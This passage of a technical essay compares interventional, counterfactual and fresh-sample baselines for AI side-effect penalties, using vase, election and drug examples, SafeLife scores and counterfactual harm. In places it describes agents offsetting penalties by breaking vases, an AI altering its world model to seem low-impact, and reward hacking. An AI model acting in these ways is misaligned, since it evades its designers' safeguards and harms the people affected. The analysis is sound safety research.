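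- the **counterfactual penalty**, Δ_cf(π) = E[d(sₜ(π, u); sₜ(π′, u))], where both runs have the same noise u;
- the **fresh-sample penalty**, Δ_fresh(π) = E[d(sₜ(π, u); sₜ(π′, v))], where u and v are independent.

The fresh-sample penalty is also interventional by Wu and Wang's test because it depends only on the two separate distributions. Only Δ_cf depends on the joint distribution of the outcomes.

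The natural choice for W is the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, because it is built from the same d. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains it as a transport problem in which one distribution is the supply of probability at each state and the other is the demand. Each move from state x to state y adds the amount of probability moved times d(x; y) to a total. The distance is the smallest total that meets the demand.

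A transport plan of this kind is a coupling: a joint distribution λ over pairs of states (x, y) in which x on its own has the distribution P(π) and y on its own has the distribution P(π′). In symbols,

W(P(π), P(π′)) = min over all couplings λ of E[d(x; y)]

The interventional penalty can never exceed either of the other two:

1. Draw u once and run both policies with it. The first state has the distribution P(π) and the second has the distribution P(π′), because changing the policy does not change the distribution of the noise. The pair is therefore a coupling, as De Lara (2025) explains in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, and its average cost is Δ_cf(π).
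2. Draw u and v independently and run one policy with each. The two states again have the distributions P(π) and P(π′), so this is a coupling too. Its average cost is Δ_fresh(π).
3. W is the minimum over all couplings, including these. Hence Δ_int(π) ≤ Δ_cf(π) and Δ_int(π) ≤ Δ_fresh(π).

The proof doesn't require d to be symmetric, so it also covers measures that count only losses, but W must use the same d as the other penalties. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) defines total variation, another common distance between distributions, as the smallest probability with which two coupled outcomes differ at all. Suppose the agent always shifts the vase by a centimetre, the vase would otherwise have stayed put, and d measures the shift in metres. The counterfactual penalty is then 0.01 but the total variation is 1, so the inequality fails if total variation replaces W.

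If the agent follows the baseline policy, Δ_int is 0 because the two distributions are the same. Δ_cf is also 0 because the two runs are the same, provided they share any randomness in the baseline policy's choices. Since 0 is the lowest possible penalty, neither definition creates an interference incentive, but Δ_fresh may.

### The vase numbers

In the vase example, d is 1 if exactly one of the two vases is broken and 0 otherwise. The earth mover's distance is then the difference between the two probabilities of breaking, which equals the total variation distance.

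The example needs a fourth action to separate the counterfactual penalty from the interventional one. Suppose the room has two tables and the vase is on the left one. The person bumps into the left table on 10% of visits, the right table on another 10%, and neither on the other 80%. Blocking the person protects both tables. The fourth action is for the agent to move the vase to the right table, and d does not depend on where the vase is.

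| Policy | Chance that the vase breaks | Δ_int | Δ_cf | Δ_fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (baseline) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Block the person | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Move the vase | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

All three penalties agree for blocking the person and for breaking the vase. The vase's outcome is certain under each of these policies, and a distribution concentrated on a single outcome has only one coupling with any other distribution.

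Moving the vase leaves its chance of breaking at 10%, so the interventional penalty is 0. The counterfactual penalty is 0.20, because on 10% of visits the move saves a vase that would have broken, and on another 10% it breaks one that would have survived. Moving the vase is therefore better than blocking the person under Δ_int but worse under Δ_cf.

This row also shows that the counterfactual penalty can be higher than the fresh-sample penalty. The inequality only guarantees that neither falls below Δ_int. With independent runs, both vases sometimes break, which counts as no difference. With shared noise this never happens, because the person never bumps into both tables on the same visit. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) describes counterfactual reasoning in general as a choice of how to match two fixed distributions, and the shared-noise matching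 in this example gives a high penalty.

### Before and after the action

All three penalties so far are averages over the noise, as they would appear to a designer or an agent comparing policies before anything has happened. It is also possible to judge a run afterwards, given its observed history h. For the counterfactual penalty, this means averaging only over the noise that is still possible:

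Δ_cf(π | h) = E[d(sₜ; sₜ(π′, u)) | h]

In the bump example, the agent that blocked the person gets a penalty of 0.5 after a bump and about 0.012 otherwise. A bump occurs on 18% of visits, so the average penalty is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 ≈ 0.10, the same as the penalty calculated beforehand. The two match in general. Buesing and colleagues prove that averaging a counterfactual distribution over the observations gives the interventional distribution, because the inferred noise, averaged over all possible observations, has its original distribution. Conditioning on the history changes how the penalty is spread across runs but not its average, so an agent that maximizes expected reward has the same incentives either way.

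Oberst and Sontag use this fact to examine medical treatment policies. They split the expected difference in reward between a learned policy and the observed treatment into differences for individual patients, so doctors can look at the cases where the model predicts the greatest change. They demonstrate the method on simulated patients with sepsis.

The interventional penalty does not carry over to single runs in this way. After a run there is only one actual state, and the only way to couple it with the baseline distribution is to pair it with every baseline outcome in proportion to that outcome's probability. The distance averaged over visits therefore equals the fresh-sample penalty, and the agent again has an incentive to block the person. The interventional penalty avoids that incentive only if it compares distributions predicted in advance. It is a property of a policy, so a designer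 can't subtract it from the reward in each state the agent reaches.

Blame also depends on whether harm is measured before acting or once the outcome is known. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines both measures. An action's harm is how much more utility a person would have had under a default action, or zero if they would have had no more. This is a counterfactual penalty with utility in place of reachability. In the paper's example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so the earth mover's distance from no treatment is 0.3 for each. The expected harm is 0 for the first treatment, because it never kills anyone who would have lived, and 0.1 for the second. Once a patient has died after the second treatment, the harm is 0.1/0.2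 = 0.5, the probability that this patient would have survived without it.

Judgements made after the fact depend on inferring the noise correctly. Buesing and colleagues warn that a mistake in this inference can lead to blaming the agent's actions for a bad outcome that the environment caused. In the room with the vase, if an observer overestimates how often careful visitors bump into the agent, they will treat a bump as weaker evidence that the vase was in danger. They will then penalize the agent too little for stepping in.

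## Interventional baselines: comparing distributions of outcomes

An interventional penalty needs no inference about the noise in a particular run, because it compares only how likely each outcome is under the agent's policy and under the baseline policy. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out an early version. They had in mind an AI powerful enough to take a harmless goal to extremes, for example by shutting down the internet to filter spam. Their AI maximizes

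U = u − μR

which has the same form as the penalised reward, with u for the task, R for the impact and μ in place of β. They give u an upper limit that the AI can get close to without much difficulty, so that no gain in u can make up for a large impact.

### A switch that fails at random

The baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. To make this a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the start signal along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of stopping it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the signal fails and the AI stays off. The AI has a low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X. Failures can be extremely rare, since the probability of an outcome given ¬X doesn't depend on how often ¬X happens. Armstrong had already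 described the device in a post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*.

P(V | X) is a conditional probability, on the lowest of Pearl's three levels, whereas an interventional penalty uses P(V | do(X)). Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that a causal comparison might be preferable, but they use conditional probabilities for simplicity. The two probabilities are equal for a random switch, where X depends only on its own noise term and the outcome is V = g(X, U), with U being all the other noise.

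1. Observing X = x gives no information about U, because the noise terms are independent. P(V | X = x) is therefore the distribution of g(x, U), with U distributed as before.
2. Imposing do(X = x) fixes x and leaves U alone, which gives the distribution of g(x, U) again.

If a person decides when to start the AI, step 1 can fail. Suppose half of all days are busy, and the vase breaks on 18% of busy days and 2% of quiet ones. An operator starts the robot on 90% of busy days and 10% of quiet ones, and the robot does nothing. The vase then breaks on 16.4% of the days when the robot is on and 3.6% of the days when it is off, so R is 0.128 even though the robot has no effect on the vase. The robot could lower R by protecting the vase, so conditioning on a switch that isn't random has created an interference incentive. With the noisy wire, both rates are 10% and R is 0.

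*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) notes that an AI that learns about the world from records faces the same problem. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that doesn't know the true causal model has to set the action itself, regardless of everything else, to sample the action's effects.

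The wire ensures that nothing influences both the switch and the outcome, but the two worlds can still differ in more than the AI's decisions. If the signal fails, the designers will probably notice and try again, so the baseline world soon contains a running AI too. If the signal gets through, news of the AI alone could affect economic policy or later AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore seal the AI in a box, mainly to stop people outside from seeing whether it is on.

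### Grouping similar worlds

*The mathematics of reduced impact* proposes coarse graining, which means grouping similar worlds into categories and asking that each category be about as likely with the AI as without it. Comparing the probability of each exact world would be useless, because a world that contains the running AI has probability 0 given ¬X, and a world without it has probability 0 given X.

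Armstrong and Levinstein build the categories from a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of them. V is the list of values these variables take in a given world, and two worlds belong to the same category if they have the same V. The impact is

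R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible values of V. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only has to estimate how its own plans would change their probabilities. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. An AI already in control of the world could set them all to their usual values, so the penalty has to stop it before then. The list also has to leave out anything tied too closely to the switch. The AI's own electricity use would give it away at once, while the electricity use of the whole county might not.

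The maximum works badly with so many variables. With just 20, each independently on or off with equal probability, every combination has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI permanently fixes one variable at "on", half of the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible. No single probability changes by more than about one in a million, so R is about 0.000001, although the AI has changed that variable in half of all cases. Taking the maximum over sets of combinations instead gives the total variation distance, which is 0.5 here. The two measures agree for a single vase. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

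A reward based on this idea can also easily fail to compare distributions. Naiff and Goel restate the measure for Markov decision processes and suggest, as one option, the average of the largest difference between the actual and baseline features. If the actual and baseline features are drawn independently, this average is the same as the fresh-sample penalty.

### The breakfast and the election

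Armstrong and Levinstein argue for comparing probabilities mainly because the world is chaotic, so tiny differences grow until they affect everything. For example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the morning of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that vote. The breakfast decided the election, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it should not count as a high impact, because many other trivial events could have swung a race that close.

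Suppose each candidate has a 50% chance of winning whatever the voter eats, and the breakfast changes later events so much that the result with apricots is independent of the result with biscuits. Let the deviation be 1 if the winner differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. Serving apricots has an interventional penalty of 0, because Alice's chance is still 50%, but a counterfactual penalty of 0.5, because the winner changes in half of all cases. An AI that rigs the election so that Alice always wins gets a penalty of 0.5 under both baselines. The counterfactual baseline therefore gives serving apricots the same penalty as rigging the election, while the interventional baseline penalizes only the rigging.

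This depends on chaos changing which outcome occurs without changing how likely each outcome is. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* defends that view of the butterfly effect, arguing that a butterfly's wings can make the difference between a storm and no storm, but that it is a mistake to say they change the storm's probability. An earlier draft of the paper illustrates why with a simple chaotic system. Two separate regions of starting states spread out, and by step 25 both are close to the same long-run distribution, so knowing which region the system started in barely helps predict where it is by then.

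The argument holds even if the world is fundamentally deterministic. *A Butterfly's View of Probability* defines an event's probability in a deterministic but chaotic world, roughly as the share of small disturbances to the world after which the event happens.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that chaotic environments cause problems for an agent penalized for departing from a single baseline run. Almost any action leads to a very different state and so carries a large penalty. A high penalty weight makes the agent do nothing, while a weight low enough to let it act no longer prevents real damage. They call this problem an inaction incentive. It matters most when the environment is sensitive to actions that nearly every task needs, such as moving around. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set off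 large changes, the agent can avoid them and still do its task.

As a remedy, Lindner and colleagues propose comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. At the time, they knew of no penalty that did this.

### Coarse features can be chaotic too

Coarse graining alone would not solve the problem because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, small disturbances can also affect coarse features such as the weather. The winner of an election is a very coarse feature, yet in the breakfast example it changes half the time. The interventional penalty for breakfast is 0 because it averages over events the AI can't foresee.

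How much the AI can foresee therefore matters. Let I be what it knows before it acts, and take the average interventional penalty given I:

E[W(P(π | I), P(π′ | I))]

If I contains nothing, this is Δ_int. If I contains all the noise, each distribution shrinks to a single outcome and the formula gives Δ_cf. For anything in between, the penalty lies between the two:

1. Pairing the outcomes separately for each value of I is one way of pairing them overall. Its cost can't be below the cheapest overall pairing, which is Δ_int.
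2. Pairing outcomes with the same noise is one way of pairing them for each value of I. The cheapest pairing can't cost more than this, and its average cost is Δ_cf.

An AI that could predict the voter's reaction would thus have a penalty of up to 0.5 for breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on limits to the AI's predictive ability, because its two probabilities for an outcome will tend to be close if it has trouble predicting that outcome. Lindner and colleagues reply that designers shouldn't want to limit prediction, since an agent needs it to avoid side effects. But the research project AI Impacts notes that chaos theory can show that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty.

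Ignorance lowers the penalty for serious effects too. Naiff and Goel warn that an AI could alter its own world model until it believed its impact was low. They also give an example of a predictable but unimportant effect, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the features measure how much mass has moved, killing everyone on Earth counts as trivial by comparison. Averaging over chance doesn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of features.

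### How SafeLife scores side effects

Wainwright and Eckersley use a comparison of distributions to score agents in SafeLife, their environment based on the Game of Life. The score is for testing only. Calculating it requires a full simulation, and an agent trained on it would learn to pass the test rather than to avoid side effects in general. The calculation has five steps:

1. The agent plays an episode that ends at time t. The simulation then runs on, and the program records 1,000 successive states.
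2. A copy of the starting board runs for t steps without the agent, and then for another 1,000 steps, which the program also records.
3. For every position and every type of cell, the program calculates a density in each set, meaning the share of the 1,000 states in which that position holds that type of cell.
4. For each type, it calculates the earth mover's distance between the two density maps. Moving one unit of density across k squares costs tanh(k/5), which is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and nearly 1 for long distances. If one map has more density in total, adding or removing a unit costs 1.
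5. For the published results, Wainwright and Eckersley divide this distance by the largest value possible on that level.

On a deterministic board, two runs without the agent are identical, so the distance between them is 0. With spawners, two such runs differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, because 1,000 states are too few to determine the densities exactly. This noise floor shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded states, so 4,000 states would reduce it to about 5% and 100,000 to about 1%.

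The method takes 1,000 samples from one run of the board instead of running it 1,000 times. This assumes the system is ergodic, meaning here that a single long run passes through the possible states about as often as they occur across many separate runs. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this a good approximation for SafeLife. Patterns settle into still or repeating forms unless the board has spawners, in which case the random patterns grow and regrow within far fewer than 1,000 steps.

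Approximating the distribution from a single run would work badly for the vase. After the person's visit, the vase stays either broken or intact for all 1,000 recorded states, so its density is 0 or 1 rather than the 0.9 that an average over many runs would give. Comparing two such runs brings back the fresh-sample penalty and its incentive to block the person. Recording more states from each run wouldn't help. The approximation works only where the effects of past events soon fade, so it fails for irreversible side effects.

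Where the environment does recover its usual statistics after a disturbance, the score meets the requirement from the election argument. One group of levels contains fragile, repeating green patterns and robust, random yellow ones. An agent that walks through the yellow cells alters the later course of that run, but the pattern soon regrows with the same densities. Walking through the green cells does lasting damage, so a safe agent should take the yellow route, which the score favours.

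### How trained agents scored

Agents did badly on these navigation levels. Without a penalty, they reached the exit in 64% of episodes, with green damage at 0.62 of the maximum. When Wainwright and Eckersley trained them with even a small starting-state penalty (λ = 0.1), the agents reached the exit in only 6.7% of episodes, and green damage was no lower, at 0.65. With λ = 0.2, the figures were 3.4% and 0.75.

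As described earlier, this penalty led agents to destroy yellow growth on the levels with spawners and red cells to remove. The episode lengths are consistent with this, averaging 131 steps without a penalty and 988 at λ = 0.5, close to the limit of about 1,000. On the spawner levels where the task is to build patterns, raising λ from 0 to 1.0 cut the share of the task completed from 0.48 to 0.29, while green damage fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. Green damage dropped to 0.07 at λ = 1.5, when the agents had almost stopped working on the task. It varies so much between levels that its standard deviation is about as large as its average up to λ = 1.0.

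Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a second agent solely to avoid side effects, and penalized the working agent when its action probabilities differed from the second agent's. On levels where patterns change by themselves and the task is to remove cells, an agent with the ordinary penalty caused few side effects but failed at the task, while the SARL agents did better at the task. Even a safe agent trained on static levels with a different task could guide the working agent. SARL compares probabilities of actions and uses the distributions of outcomes only for the final score.

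### Distributions as a training penalty

The closest thing to Lindner and colleagues' proposal comes from work on reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a flawed reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize the difference between two occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

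μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

The term 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages over chance before the comparison, so an agent that follows the base policy has a penalty of exactly 0, even in a random environment. The deviation measure is the χ² divergence, which is the sum of μ_π²/μ_base over all states and actions, minus 1. Applied to the vase alone, it gives 1/0.9 − 1 ≈ 0.11 for blocking the person and 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 for breaking the vase.

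Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the flawed and true rewards are correlated under the base policy, the flawed reward minus a suitable penalty on differences in occupancy measures sets a lower limit on the improvement in the true reward. They tested this penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training. In every environment, it gave a higher true reward than penalizing differences in action choices.

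The method doesn't transfer directly to side effects. The divergence is infinite if the agent reaches a state that the base policy never reaches, so doing nothing can't serve as the base policy for an agent that has to move. Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from policies that already behave sensibly, such as a standard model of human driving.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested four gridworlds with ten random seeds each and found that, in many cases, no penalty weight would rank good behaviour above both a cautious starting policy and a policy that exploits the reward. This can happen when the exploit earns more observed reward than the good behaviour and stays at least as close to the starting policy, because the exploit then ranks higher at every weight.

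Most recent work on side effects doesn't compare distributions of outcomes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility by replacing the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during use and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the rate of harm relative to a reference policy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* runs each language model once per task and replays its changes in a simulated office where the same changes always have the same result, so it has no distribution to compare.

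### Block the person, then break the vase

Moving the vase to the other table had an interventional penalty of 0 because it left the chance of breaking at 10%. The interventional penalty is also 0 if the agent decides the outcome itself, by blocking the person on every visit and breaking the vase at random 10% of the time. The counterfactual penalty in this second case is 0.18, because on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of visits the agent saves a vase that would have broken, and on another 9% it breaks one that would have survived. Krakovna and colleagues want to rule out both kinds of interference.

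Strictly speaking, this is not an interference incentive, because the plan only ties with doing nothing. But any task reward, however small, can break the tie. Suppose that keeping the person out of the room saves the agent some time. The vase now always survives, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.10β. If the agent then breaks the vase with probability q, the penalty becomes β · |0.1 − q|, which is zero at q = 0.1, so the agent has a reason to break the vase. This is another case of offsetting, in which the agent restores a probability instead of a state.

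Someone who cares only about the number of broken vases may see nothing wrong with this, since the number hasn't changed. But the same reasoning would rate the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example as equally good, although only one of them ever kills a patient. The penalty can also be 0 when the agent's choice isn't random, for example if the vase is in its way on 10% of visits and it breaks the vase on exactly those visits.

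One reply is to compare the distributions separately for each situation the agent can observe before it acts. Suppose the person is in a hurry on 20% of visits and breaks the vase on 40% of those but only 2.5% of the others, so the overall rate is still 10%. An agent that blocks everyone and breaks the vase at a flat 10% now differs from the person's rate by 0.3 on hurried visits and 0.075 on the rest, for an average penalty of 0.12. But it can bring this penalty back to 0 by breaking the vase on 40% of hurried visits and 2.5% of the others. The counterfactual penalty for this plan is 0.135. The more the agent can observe, the less it can substitute its own breakages for the person's without penalty, but it loses this option entirely only when it can foresee exactly which vases would break.

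The agent must not be able to influence the situation. Armstrong and Levinstein also condition on later events, but for a different purpose: they want the AI's advice to have an effect without incurring a penalty. In one version, the owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold, and R compares only worlds with that announcement. Without the AI, such growth is more likely in a boom. The selected baseline worlds would therefore contain more booms than the worlds with the AI, and the AI could lower R by causing a boom. In another version, the advice names one of 1,000 stocks, a random choice replaces it if the AI is off, and the announcement is that the stock beat all the others. This avoids the problem because the random choice succeeds one time in 1,000 whatever the market does.

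Another reply is to add finer variables. Suppose the features also record whether the person was on course to hit the vase. Under the baseline, the person is either on course and the vase breaks (probability 0.1), or off course and the vase stays intact (0.9). Under the agent's plan, these combinations have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.81, and the other two, on course but intact and off course but broken, have 0.09 each. The total variation distance is 0.18, the same as the counterfactual penalty, because the features now record the relevant noise. Recording every detail that decides an election would likewise return the breakfast's penalty to 0.5.

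The features can instead record how the outcome came about, for example whether the person got across the room. The person always does by default and never does under the agent's plan, so the distributions differ completely even without any record of the noise. The election shows why such features are necessary. If an AI throws away the ballots and declares a winner by tossing a coin, Alice's chance is still 50%, and the declared winner is independent of the one the voters would have chosen. Both are also true in the apricot case, so no penalty that depends only on the actual and default winners, whether interventional or counterfactual, can give the two cases different scores. A variable for whether the declared winner got the most votes separates them, because the ballots still decide the winner in the apricot case.

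## Counterfactual baselines: holding the randomness fixed

An agent that blocks the person and then breaks the vase at random gets no interventional penalty if it breaks the vase as often as the person would have. A counterfactual baseline does penalize this agent, because the agent's run and the baseline run share the same chance events, so breaking a vase on one visit doesn't cancel out saving one on another.

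### Interference with the seed fixed

Krakovna and colleagues suggest refining their definition of interference along these lines. They would fix the environment's random seed first, and then ask whether any policy scores better than the baseline policy on the auxiliary reward alone. Let u be the seed, meaning all the noise in a run. The no-reward value of a policy π with that noise is

W_u(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · r_aux(sₜ(π, u), sₜ(π′, u))

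The auxiliary reward depends on both the agent's state and the baseline state, which come from the same seed u. An interference incentive exists if W_u(π) > W_u(π′) for some policy π and some seed u that can occur.

For the vase, the seed decides whether the person is on course to hit it. The table gives the counterfactual penalty in each case.

| Policy | Person on course (10% of visits) | Person not on course (90%) | Average |
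|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the person | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Block, then break the vase 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Doing nothing has the lowest possible penalty in both columns, so the penalty creates no incentive to interfere. Blocking the person and then breaking the vase at random has a penalty in both.

A baseline policy that is optimal for every seed is also optimal on average, so the refined definition is at least as strict as the original, and it can be stricter. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for an intact vase, minus 0.2 if the agent blocks the person. Doing nothing earns 0.9 on average and blocking earns 0.8, so there is no interference incentive under the original definition. But on visits when the person is on course to break the vase, doing nothing earns 0 and blocking earns 0.8. An agent with a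 good enough camera would block the person on exactly those visits.

The refined definition works in a simulator, where the designer can reset the seed and run the baseline policy again, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to implement it elsewhere. Even in a simulator, each random number has to be assigned to a particular event. If the simulator draws all its numbers from a single stream, one extra draw in the agent's run shifts every later number, and the two runs no longer have the same chance events.

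### The proof, seed by seed

Holding the seed fixed repairs the proof that the future-task reward creates no interference incentive. Suppose, as before, that the current task never ends. For a given time and future task, let N be the number of steps the agent needs to reach the goal and N′ the number the reference agent needs, both under the same noise u.

1. The agent earns γ^max(N, N′) for the task, which is at most γ^N′.
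2. If the agent follows the baseline policy, it is in the same state as the reference agent, and the same noise then gives both the same number of steps. So N = N′, and the agent earns exactly γ^N′.
3. N′ depends on the seed but not on anything the agent does. Adding up over times and future tasks gives W_u(π) ≤ W_u(π′) for every policy π and every seed u.

For the task of putting flowers in the vase, doing nothing earned 0.81γⁿ with a fresh sample, while blocking the person earned 0.90γⁿ. With shared noise, the two vases survive or break together if the agent does nothing, so doing nothing also earns 0.90γⁿ. Tasks that need a broken vase then make doing nothing the better choice.

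Step 2 requires the two agents to share noise during the future task as well, including any randomness in their own choices. In the earlier example of a route that takes either 1 step or 5, independent noise lowers the average reward from about 0.75 to about 0.67, even if both agents start in the same state. If the agent could move to a place where the route always takes one step, it would earn 0.75 even with independent noise, so it would have a reason to depart from the baseline policy just to make its own route more reliable.

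For this reward, the proof holds even if rival policies can see the seed. Step 1 is true whatever the agent knows, because reaching the goal early earns nothing until the reference agent arrives. Whether rival policies can see the seed does matter for rewards that are safe only on average, such as the one with the 0.2 penalty for blocking.

### Offsetting returns when the agent can infer the noise

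Suppose again that keeping the person out of the room saves the agent time, and that it accepts an average penalty of 0.10β for doing so. If it then breaks the vase with probability q, regardless of what it has observed, the penalty becomes

β · (0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.9 × q) = β · (0.1 + 0.8q)

which is lowest at q = 0. Under the interventional penalty, the best choice was q = 0.1.

However, the agent may learn about the seed after it has blocked the person. Say a person on course for the vase bumps into the agent 95% of the time, and anyone else does so 5% of the time. After a bump, the probability that the vase would have broken is 0.095/0.14, or about 68%. The expected penalty is now 0.68β for leaving the vase intact and 0.32β for breaking it, so the agent breaks it. This is the same offsetting as with the vase on the conveyor belt. An agent that could infer the seed exactly would break every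 vase that the person would have broken and receive a penalty of 0.

### Counterfactual harm

The counterfactual harm of Richens and colleagues is a comparison of this kind, with a person's utility as the measure. It formalizes a common account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Let a be the action, x the context, y the actual outcome and ā a default action. U is the person's utility, and Y_ā is the outcome that ā would have produced. The harm is

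h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y), 0)

where the sum runs over the possible default outcomes y*. The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Conditioning on a, x and y is the abduction step described earlier.

In the earlier example of two treatments, Richens and colleagues assume that patients vary independently in three traits. Half are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust (0.4 × 0.5 = 20%), and treatment 2 kills only those who are allergic. With no treatment as the default and a utility of 1 for survival, the results are as follows.

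| Action | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |

Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic. The figure of 0.1 depends on these traits being independent, which survival rates alone can't confirm.

In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the increase in survival. This is an instance of a general identity:

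E[b] − E[h] = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

For any number z, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, so benefit minus harm in each case equals the actual utility minus the default utility. The average of this difference depends only on the separate distributions of the two outcomes, although average benefit and average harm each depend on how the outcomes are paired.

It follows that an agent maximizing expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this by subtracting a multiple of the harm:

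V = U − λh

The agent then needs more than 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm. For λ above 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

Holding the randomness fixed differs from ordinary risk aversion. Suppose Alice has made an $80 investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. A risk-averse assistant, which maximizes the average return minus a multiple of the variance, never makes the trade. It either raises the stakes or cancels the investment, depending on how heavily it penalizes variance. Like an agent with a fresh-sample baseline, it is penalized for randomness it didn't cause and can gain by suppressing it.

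A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone doesn't count losses that Alice would have had anyway. It makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20 because the extra return outweighs the harm, so harm aversion alone doesn't make the assistant cautious.

### Objectives based on outcomes alone

Without counterfactuals, a designer cannot prevent harm in every environment by choosing a better reward, such as one with an extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which a policy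 that maximizes the objective can take strictly harmful actions.

The condition is that, in some context, the person's utility depends on the outcome for the default action and at least two others. This means that the best outcome under any one of these actions must be better for the person than the worst outcome under any other. Medical treatment meets the condition unless, for example, a patient would rather die treated than survive untreated.

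A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose half of patients survive under the default, and half also survive under drug A and under drug B. Whether a patient survives with drug B is independent of whether they would have survived by default, so its harm is 0.25. Now compare two environments:

- Drug A does nothing, so the same patients survive as by default and its harm is 0.
- Drug A saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0.5.

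A factual objective gives each drug the same score in both environments, because the survival rates are the same. If drug B scores higher, maximising the objective selects the more harmful drug in the environment where drug A does nothing. If drug A scores higher, it selects the more harmful drug in the other environment. If the scores are equal, the more harmful drug is an allowed choice in both. The same argument applies to an interventional penalty, which also depends only on the separate distributions.

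The theorem has two limits. First, its proof restricts which actions the agent can choose between. If the default were always available, an objective that rewarded only the default would never be strictly harmful. Second, when the objective is expected utility, the theorem applies only to exact ties, since an action that maximizes utility can't be strictly harmful unless another action has equal utility. The harm-penalized objective is never strictly harmful when λ is above 0, because an action with at least as much utility and less harm always scores higher.

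### The drug-dose study

Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They used a published model, fitted to randomized trials, to predict how much symptoms improve at each daily dose. Utility was the improvement, and the default was a dose of zero. The average effect was largest at 19.3 mg, but with λ = 100 the best dose was 17.3 mg. Harm rises steeply near 19.3 mg, so a lower dose can cut harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%, or by 50% while reducing it by 0.2%.

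These percentages apply to a very small amount of harm. With the model's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an average improvement of 10.4 points. A dose of roughly 16.3 mg cuts that harm by 90%, to about 0.0005 points. The study therefore shows that the method can pick out a less harmful dose, but not that the standard dose does much harm in this model. The model covers only symptom improvement, so it leaves out harm from the drug's medical side effects. It also assumes that part of a patient's unexplained variation would be the same at any dose, so that this part cancels when the two outcomes are compared.

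### How harm differs from a side effect

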